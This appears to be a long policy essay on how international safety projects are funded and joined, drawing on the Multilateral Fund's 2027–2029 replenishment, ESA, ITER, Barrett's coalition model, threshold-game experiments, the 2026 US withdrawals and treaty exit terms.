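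Before each negotiation, the parties ask the treaty's technical panel how much the fund will need. For 2027–2029 the panel worked out how much each country would have to reduce its use of the chemicals and what each reduction would cost. It deducted 15% to account for foreign-owned factories, which the fund does not pay for, then added the cost of offices, training and other regular support. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) put the total at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Much of the range depends on how much of the work on HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, the fund pays for by 2029 rather than later.

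Donors criticized the estimate when the panel presented it in Bangkok. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted figures based on the amounts countries actually use, not the maximum the treaty allows. New Zealand complained that overestimates had left the fund with a lot of unspent money. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted contributions to match the needs the panel had identified. The panel conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic to assume 19 more countries would soon ratify the rules on HFCs.

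By November the panel had lowered its range slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report from the final negotiations in Kigali. Early on 7 November, the parties agreed on $695 million, 57% of the low end of that range. The Ozone Secretariat lists $360 million of this as new contributions and $335 million as money carried over.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
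|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The $360 million is the smallest amount of new money since the fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates thought it fell short of what countries will need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The large amount carried over gives donors a reasonable argument for paying less, but it is weaker evidence that countries need less, because money can also go unspent when projects take a long time to prepare.

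The panel's estimate gave both sides a detailed calculation to argue about, so donors had to say which assumptions they rejected, but it did not decide the result. A panel on existential risk could produce a similar estimate for a fund that pays for disease surveillance in poorer countries, since the cost of laboratories and staff is fairly easy to estimate. The cost of safety research would be much harder to estimate because nobody knows how much work a solution will take.

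The monitoring stations also needed more than money. In Kigali, possible host countries worried about legal liability and control over their data, and the parties again failed to agree on operating arrangements.

### A voluntary campaign

An appeal for donations can work well when donors can see exactly what they are buying. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban needed to replace its ageing laboratory near The Hague, where staff prepare for inspections and test the quality of other laboratories. Separately from members' regular dues, it raised about €34 million from 57 countries, the European Union and a few other donors. The new Centre for Chemistry and Technology opened in May 2023.

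Fewer than a third of the organisation's 193 members gave money, but the campaign did not need the rest to contribute. It had a fixed target and was raising money for a building, and the poisonings and chemical attacks of the preceding years had made the need obvious. The centre also needs money for staff and maintenance every year, which is harder to raise because donors have no new building to open.

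Appeals that have to succeed every year have a worse record. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022. At the climate summit in November 2025, it received only $134.93 million in pledges (IIED, *Putting pledges into practice*). Pledges can also collapse suddenly. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that governments' promises of public climate finance for developing countries fell by more than 70% in 2026. The IPCC's trust fund, which also depends on gifts, has had similar difficulties. A treaty should therefore use fundraising campaigns for buildings and equipment, and pay for salaries another way.

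### Opt-in programmes

The European Space Agency combines compulsory and optional payments. All 23 member states pay for its science programme and basic running costs in proportion to their national income. For most other programmes, each government decides whether to join and how much to offer. Under the agency's convention, a member takes part in these programmes unless it formally declares that it is not interested. Ministers settle the sums at a meeting about every three years. In Bremen in November 2025, they committed a record €22.1 billion.

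Two rules make it easier for governments to join. The agency tries to place contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country has paid, so a minister can tell parliament that the money will support jobs at home. A participant may also withdraw if a programme's cost rises more than 20% above the original budget. The contract rule can keep the agency from using the best supplier, because that supplier may be in a country that has already received its share.

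Opt-in programmes can still fail for lack of sponsors. In December 2016, too few ministers offered money for a European spacecraft that would have watched at close range as NASA deliberately hit an asteroid. NASA went ahead without it in 2022, as theory predicts for a project that needs only one capable state, and changed the asteroid's orbit. European ministers had funded a cheaper successor, Hera, in 2019 for about €360 million, and it left in October 2024 to inspect the damage.

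An opt-in version of the $50 million project could have ten members that pay $5 million each. If one leaves before the work starts, the other nine pay $5.56 million each, an increase of 11%. If two leave, the rest pay 25% more, which is still a smaller increase than losing one 22% payer would cause under the treaty-wide scale. Equal shares make the group less dependent on any single government. This advantage disappears if the members divide the cost by national income and one is far richer than the others.

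The drawback is that joining costs more. A state with a 1% share would pay $0.5 million under the treaty-wide scale but $5 million as one of the ten, so only states that expect a large benefit will join. The rest of the world uses the result for free. Whether the ten stay together depends on what each would lose by leaving, which might be very little if the project produces a published test method. They could pay the whole sum into an account at the start, or agree that a state that leaves early still owes its share of the contracts already signed.

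### Contributions in kind

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The EU is responsible for about 45% of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for about 9% each. Instead of paying cash, the members make around 90% of these contributions by building components at home and shipping them to France. Governments liked this arrangement because their own companies would get the orders and learn how to build a fusion reactor.

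When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to start in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers proposed to begin research in 2034 and to start using the fuel for full fusion experiments in 2039. They also asked for another €5 billion. Outside estimates of the total cost exceed €20 billion, but nobody has an exact figure because the project values each component at an amount agreed in advance, and the member that builds it covers any extra cost without having to publish it.

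Sharing out the components contributed to the delays. Several countries made sections of the same machine, and one member's late or faulty part could hold up all the others. For example, engineers found that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel deviated too far from the design to be welded together as planned. They also found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes. Repairs took years. A single builder with a cash budget might have avoided some of this, although the first reactor of its kind would probably have been late anyway.

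In-kind payment works much better when the pieces do not have to fit together. In the seismic tests of the 1980s and 1990s, each government ran its own stations. If a station broke, its data were lost, but the others could carry on. The laboratories in the virus comparison would be in the same position, so they could contribute their own staff and equipment, while the participants pay cash for the few things that have to be identical, mainly the samples and the coordinator's work.

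ITER has also kept rivals working together. Russia remained a member and kept delivering components after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No government had to send money to Moscow, and expelling Russia would have left the others without parts they needed.

### Companies and foundations

Private donors already pay for some international work, and the draft mechanism for biological cooperation would accept money from them. Foundations can often decide faster than parliaments and can support research that embarrasses powerful governments. If a company profits from a technology that endangers other people, it seems fair that it should pay for some of the safety research.

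The main objection is that whoever pays can influence the work. A foundation can do this without falsifying anything, by funding one question and not another, and a panel's staff may learn which proposals attract donors. The conflict of interest is sharper for companies, since an AI company that paid for a comparison of safety tests could press for tests on which its own models do well. Voters also cannot remove the head of a foundation or a company. A foundation that replaced the entire American share of the climate secretariat's budget would pay more than China does.

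Defenders of private money reply that governments also have interests, and often stronger ones. A country with nuclear weapons has more reason to obstruct a study of nuclear winter than most foundations do. Governments also attach conditions to their gifts. At the science center in Moscow, for example, each funding government chose which projects to support. On this view, independence depends more on the rules for spending the money than on its source.

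The reply is right about rules, but rules do not make private money reliable. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of research on nuclear weapons policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Governments also withdraw, but they can bind themselves by treaty. A generous donor may also reduce the pressure on a government to pay, since the work continues without its contribution.

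Taking money from companies through a compulsory charge is safer than accepting gifts from them. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used something close to this since 2011. Manufacturers of influenza vaccines, medicines and tests that use the WHO's influenza surveillance network together pay about $28 million a year, set at half of the network's running costs. They get access to virus samples in return, but they do not choose how the WHO spends the money. A similar charge on the largest AI developers could pay for joint safety tests. Governments would have to collect it, and developers in countries outside the treaty could avoid it. It would therefore work only if the main AI countries took part.

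Foundations are most useful at the start, when a panel needs a small sum to find out whether a larger project is worth proposing. The treaty could require them to pay into a common fund without naming a project, and limit any private donor to perhaps 10% of that fund. On a $50 million project, this would cap a single foundation at $5 million, the same as one of the ten states pays in the opt-in example. The panel's salaries should come from assessed contributions, because the panel may have to criticise a donor.

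## Which states join and which stay out

A state may stay out of a joint project because it expects to benefit without contributing (free riding), distrusts the other members, lacks the scientists to take part, or has laws against working with one of the participants. *How to save the world*, by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, lists five obstacles to action on existential risk: geopolitical competition, vested interests, short-term thinking, ill-equipped bureaucracies and disinformation. The list does not include free riding, whose effects economists have worked out in detail.

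### Barrett's coalition model

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a model in which all states are alike. A state that contributes to a project pays c, and its contribution gives b to every state, including itself. Because b is smaller than c, no state gains by contributing alone. States first decide whether to sign an agreement. The members then choose together whether to contribute, while each outsider decides for itself. If k members contribute:

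gain of each member = kb − c

gain of each outsider = kb

Contributing is worthwhile for members only if kb is larger than c, and the coalition settles at the smallest k that meets this condition.

Suppose there are twelve states, and each contribution costs the contributor $10 million and gives every state $3 million. Three members would get back only $9 million each, so they would not contribute. Four members would get back $12 million each, a gain of $2 million. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and it would lose that gain, so it stays. A fifth state would gain $5 million by joining but $12 million by staying out, so it stays out. Four states therefore pay and eight benefit without paying, although each of the twelve would gain $26 million if all of them paid.

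If the members threatened to stop work unless every state joined, nobody would believe them, because eleven contributing states would still gain $23 million each by carrying on if the twelfth refused. Barrett gets the same result even when every state keeps the promises it has signed, because international law does not oblige states to sign.

The model also implies that large coalitions form when there is little to gain. If each contribution gave every state only $0.9 million, all twelve states would have to join to cover the cost. None could leave without ending the project, so all would stay, and each would gain $0.8 million.

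Almost every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which seems to contradict this. Barrett's explanation is that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still needed ways to attract poorer countries and to stop production from moving to states outside it.

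Real states are not alike, and a rich state with a lot at stake can pay others to join. The results also change if the project itself is different:

| Project with twelve states, each paying $10 million to take part | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contribution gives every state $3 million | 4 | $2 million | $12 million |
| The same, but the project fails with fewer than eight members | 8 | $14 million | $24 million |
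| Each contribution gives only the members $3 million each | 12 | $26 million | No outsiders |

If the project needs eight members, it fails if any of the eight leaves, so they all stay. If only members benefit, every state wants to join once at least three others have. In both cases states may hesitate at the start, because a state that contributes with too few partners loses money. They need assurance that others will join, and providing it is easier than persuading a state to stop free riding.

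### Experiments on dangerous thresholds

A shared danger can have the same effect as requiring a minimum number of members if disaster follows whenever the group does too little. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in a 2008 experiment, which *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes. Six students received €40 each. Over ten rounds, each student put €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, they kept the rest of their money; otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it.

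When the chance of loss was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, only one group in ten succeeded, and at 10%, none did. The failures at 10% were sensible, because a player who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share of the €120 target kept €20. At 90%, a player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep only €4 on average.

Barrett thinks that half the groups failed when the risk of loss was 90% mainly because the players could not communicate. A treaty asking for €20 each would have held. If one player left, the other five could pay a total of €84, leaving a gap of €36. The sixth player would have €4 left after filling the gap, which equals the average result of a failure, so paying would leave that player no worse off. The five would keep €23.20 each, and the sixth would end up with €16 less than by staying in the treaty.

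This works only if everybody knows the threshold. In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a game in which groups of ten could first exchange proposals and pledges. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, give the results for ten groups in each version:

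| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that avoided it |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | None |
| Between 135 and 165 | None |
| Between 100 and 200 | None |

Most of this pattern follows from how much one chip is worth to the player who buys it. If the group is about to reach a known threshold of 150, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The chip also pays back €0.05, so the player gets about €0.20 for €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, an extra chip is worth about €0.80, still less than its price. If the range is 10 chips wide, it is worth about €1.55, and some groups succeeded.

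If L is the loss and w is the width of the range of estimates for how much protection is enough, one more unit of protection reduces each player's expected loss by roughly L ÷ w. Halving the range therefore strengthens the motive to contribute as much as doubling the loss does. Governments already accept that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be terrible, so another report on the harm may change their view of L very little. A panel might achieve more by narrowing the range.

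The width of the range still matters in existential risk for a government that weighs a distant danger against this year's budget. In principle, if the loss is practically unlimited, L ÷ w is large however wide the range is, and each state should act without waiting for the others. Barrett makes a similar point about climate catastrophe. But governments do not spend as if this were true, perhaps because they doubt the danger or expect it to fall on their successors.

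#### Late warnings

Hurlstone and colleagues tested experimentally whether new evidence can help a group that started out uncertain. In groups of six, 240 people from an Australian university played a version of Milinski's game with pledges. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

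| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Target of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

The narrowest warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42% to 61% could be chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. With the range narrowed to $108–132, contributions of $22 each would have removed all risk, but only two of the ten groups collected enough.

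Few panels could locate the threshold for a real danger to within 10%. A panel that announced a sharp limit to spur governments on would mislead them, and would lose their trust if the limit turned out to be wrong. Even when the danger is uncertain, the panel can give governments a precise target for the project, such as eight laboratories and $5.4 million, with everyone refunded if it falls short.

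#### Students and governments

Unlike the players in these games, governments answer to voters who may resent paying more than other countries. They also differ enormously in wealth, and some would give up a gain of their own to see a rival lose. But governments can negotiate for years, sign treaties and hire analysts to do the calculations.

Some experiments have made the games more like diplomacy. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues gave half of the players a poorer start, and the richer players went on contributing less. Groups did much better when everyone could announce what they intended to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which communication helped even culturally mixed groups, though it did not sway the real free riders. It recommends building on existing goodwill before trying to persuade sceptics, which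 favours opt-in projects. *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* also supports opt-in projects, because when people can choose whether to join a group project, those who join tend to expect others to cooperate.

The success rates in these experiments can't be used to estimate how often governments would succeed. The effect of an uncertain threshold is more believable, because theory predicts it and several experiments have found it, but no one has tested it on states.

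### The American withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. They include the IPCC, the climate convention, the biodiversity panel IPBES, United Nations University, the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, a sister organization of the Moscow center that paid former weapons scientists. For UN bodies, withdrawal means that the United States stops participating and paying as far as US law allows.

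The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites cost and sovereignty as reasons for withdrawing. It argues that taxpayers had spent billions for little return and that many of the organisations promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Secretary of State Marco Rubio also described the organisations as redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, and reviews of others were continuing.

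Free riding explains only part of this. American officials can still read the IPCC's reports without paying for them, as outsiders do in Barrett's model. But a government that regards a body's work as harmful puts a negative value on b, so no membership clause will attract it. The only options are to change the project or go ahead without it.

The list of bodies gives some idea of what the administration will accept. It does not include the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention, the chemical weapons organisation or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kenny and Collinson (2026) found in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* that many international organisations lost American money in the 2025 budget year, while the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which protects fish in waters shared with Canada, received about as much as before. The United States voted against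 the members of the UN panel on AI but agreed to an AI dialogue with China. A narrow project with a visible benefit at home probably has a better chance of American support than a broad one that sounds like global government.

It is too early to measure how the withdrawals have affected research. They take away money and the time of government scientists, but university researchers can often carry on without their government, though this may be getting harder. Fisch (2026), in *USA restricts international collaboration*, relays a report that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, told some scientists they needed permission to publish with co-authors at foreign institutions and told others to end certain collaborations. The health department called these instructions a clarification of an old policy. They are separate from the January order but could affect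 a comparison of virus tests more directly, because the institutes fund much of the relevant research.

### Laws that bar joint work

A government's own law may prevent it from joining a project. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the law that funds NASA, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China. Congress can authorise an exception, and NASA can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not give away sensitive technology or involve officials linked to human rights abuses. In 2023 NASA had to notify Congress before NASA-funded scientists could apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

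The Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral work between NASA and China, so a treaty with many members can make cooperation possible where a direct agreement would be illegal. For example, NASA and China's space agency both belong to the advisory group that plans missions against dangerous asteroids. Officials may still be more cautious than the law requires. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese researchers away from a conference on distant planets, then reversed the decision after other astronomers threatened a boycott and the amendment's author pointed out that the law did not apply.

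Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a Boston laboratory counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. Research meant for open publication is mostly exempt, but equipment, unpublished methods and some software are not. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate their export controls, lists dangerous viruses and some of their genetic material, so even non-infectious samples might need a licence. China also restricts sending human genetic material and important data abroad.

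These laws have a reasonable purpose, since a shared laboratory method can also help a weapons programme. A treaty could keep the controls but reduce the delay if each party promised to decide on a project's licences within, say, 60 days. Scientists writing a proposal can also avoid the problem by choosing samples that no participant restricts.

### States that cannot take part

Many developing countries would like to join scientific projects but have too few people to send. According to UNESCO, sub-Saharan Africa had about 120 researchers per million inhabitants in 2018, compared with a world average of nearly 1,400. A ministry in a small country may have one official covering climate, chemicals and biological weapons, who cannot attend three meetings in the same month.

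Data are also scarce. A 2023 count found 37 weather radars in Africa, 291 in North America and 345 in Europe. The shortage limits what a panel can find and who can help.

Visas are a further obstacle, even for experts whose travel is paid for. Geneva, Vienna, Bonn and The Hague host many of the relevant treaty meetings, and all four are in Europe's Schengen area. In 2022, Schengen countries refused about 30% of visa applications from Africa, compared with about 18% worldwide.

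Some poorer countries stay out because they expect others to take the benefits. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories after learning that companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led the WHO to introduce a charge on manufacturers in 2011, and manufacturers also promise vaccines in return for samples. Indonesia's refusal endangered other countries, but without it there would have been little pressure to share the benefits.

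### Ways to bring states in

#### Minimum participation

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than this minimum, so the minimum probably serves to reassure the first members that they will not be alone.

Raising the minimum number of members does not necessarily bring in free riders. In the twelve-state example, a treaty could require eight members, but if only seven signed, they could gain $11 million each by changing the rule and starting anyway. An eighth state that foresaw this would stay out. The minimum is credible only if the project would fail with seven members.

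A high minimum also gives hesitant states more power, especially if the treaty names the states that must join, as the nuclear test ban treaty does. The comparison of virus tests could instead require any eight laboratories on at least three continents, so that no single government could block it.

#### Benefits for members

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with states outside the treaty, which gave countries that used the chemicals a strong reason to join. *Earth stewardship* compares this with economist William Nordhaus's proposal for countries that cut their emissions to give each other trade benefits that others would not get.

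The most valuable benefit of a safety project is often one that members should share with other states. If twelve states kept a reliable test for engineered viruses secret, an outbreak could spread unrecognised from a thirteenth. They could publish the method and still reserve smaller advantages for themselves, such as early training, a say in the design and a confidential report on each laboratory's mistakes. These would attract states that already have a laboratory, but probably not governments with no interest in the subject.

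Members also need a reason to do their share after joining. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a common fund that rewards countries for joining, staying and keeping their promises. In the virus project, each state could pay a deposit of $100,000 and get it back when its laboratory had returned complete results. The state would lose the deposit if its laboratory hid a poor score.

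#### Sanctions

Trade sanctions could punish a state for staying out, but they also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible or legitimate, and recommends dividing the climate problem among separate but linked agreements. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that tying trade to a public good at best produces a coordination game, in which the threat works if enough states expect the others to carry it out. Kohler's sanction clause would face the same difficulty.

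A $5.4 million research project is too small to justify a trade war with states that stay out. Sanctions are much easier to justify for a ban on a dangerous technology, because a single state outside the ban can endanger everybody. But the states best able to ignore a ban are usually the most expensive to sanction.

#### Paid places and observers

Paying for poorer states to take part is cheap compared with the other remedies. If a trip costs $4,000, sending two experts from each of 40 countries to two meetings a year costs $640,000. Such help brought many countries into the seismic test of 1995, which is some evidence that it works. The share of IPCC authors from developing countries and former communist economies rose from 44% in the sixth assessment to 51% in the seventh, but the IPCC had paid for their travel all along, so other changes must have helped. Experts also need laboratories,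 so paying for travel does the most good when the project also pays for equipment and a salary at home.

Observer status suits a government that is interested but unwilling to commit. The United States has never been a full member of CERN, but it contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. Generous terms for observers could make free riding easier, however. A project could therefore let observers attend meetings and read draft reports, but reserve votes and unpublished data for states that contribute money, staff or samples.

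#### Scientists without their governments

Researchers can sometimes take part when their government refuses to. In 2025, after the Trump administration had pulled back from the IPCC, a group of American universities with observer status nominated US scientists as authors for its seventh assessment.

This works well for reviewing published research, which takes little more than time and a library. But a university cannot promise access to a military laboratory, grant an export licence or commit its country to accept the results, and its researchers may depend on grants from the government that did not join. A panel should keep allowing this kind of participation, but avoid projects that depend on data only a non-participating government can release.

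### Terms for leaving

Governments join more readily if they know how they can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties set out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt with withdrawal by a single state. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the Paris Agreement and the nuclear ban treaty require a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

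Finke applies this to an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would limit the computing power used to train an AI system. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

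A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction so far of a data centre large enough to train a leading model, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the members would have time to respond before it caught up. The notice period is shorter than in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out any right to withdraw.

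That last recommendation is risky. Finke also argues that a state with too little freedom becomes more likely to break the agreement, and a powerful state can leave regardless of what the treaty allows. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid. A state that leaves in an orderly way and gives its reason at least warns the other members.

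A research project can require longer notice of withdrawal than a limit on AI can, because no rival gains a decisive lead while a member waits to leave. The remaining members also need the time more. If one of the four contributors in Barrett's model left, the other three would lose $1 million each by continuing, so they would have to find a replacement or stop. A year's notice, timed to the end of a round of work, would give them time to look for a replacement. The departing state should leave the data it has already supplied and keep confidential any secrets it has learned, and its laboratory should be free to finish the current samples.

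Projects should make it easy for former members to return. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025, each time after a change of president. A project would lose less from such reversals if former members could return at the start of any year, on the same terms as new members, without renegotiating their place.
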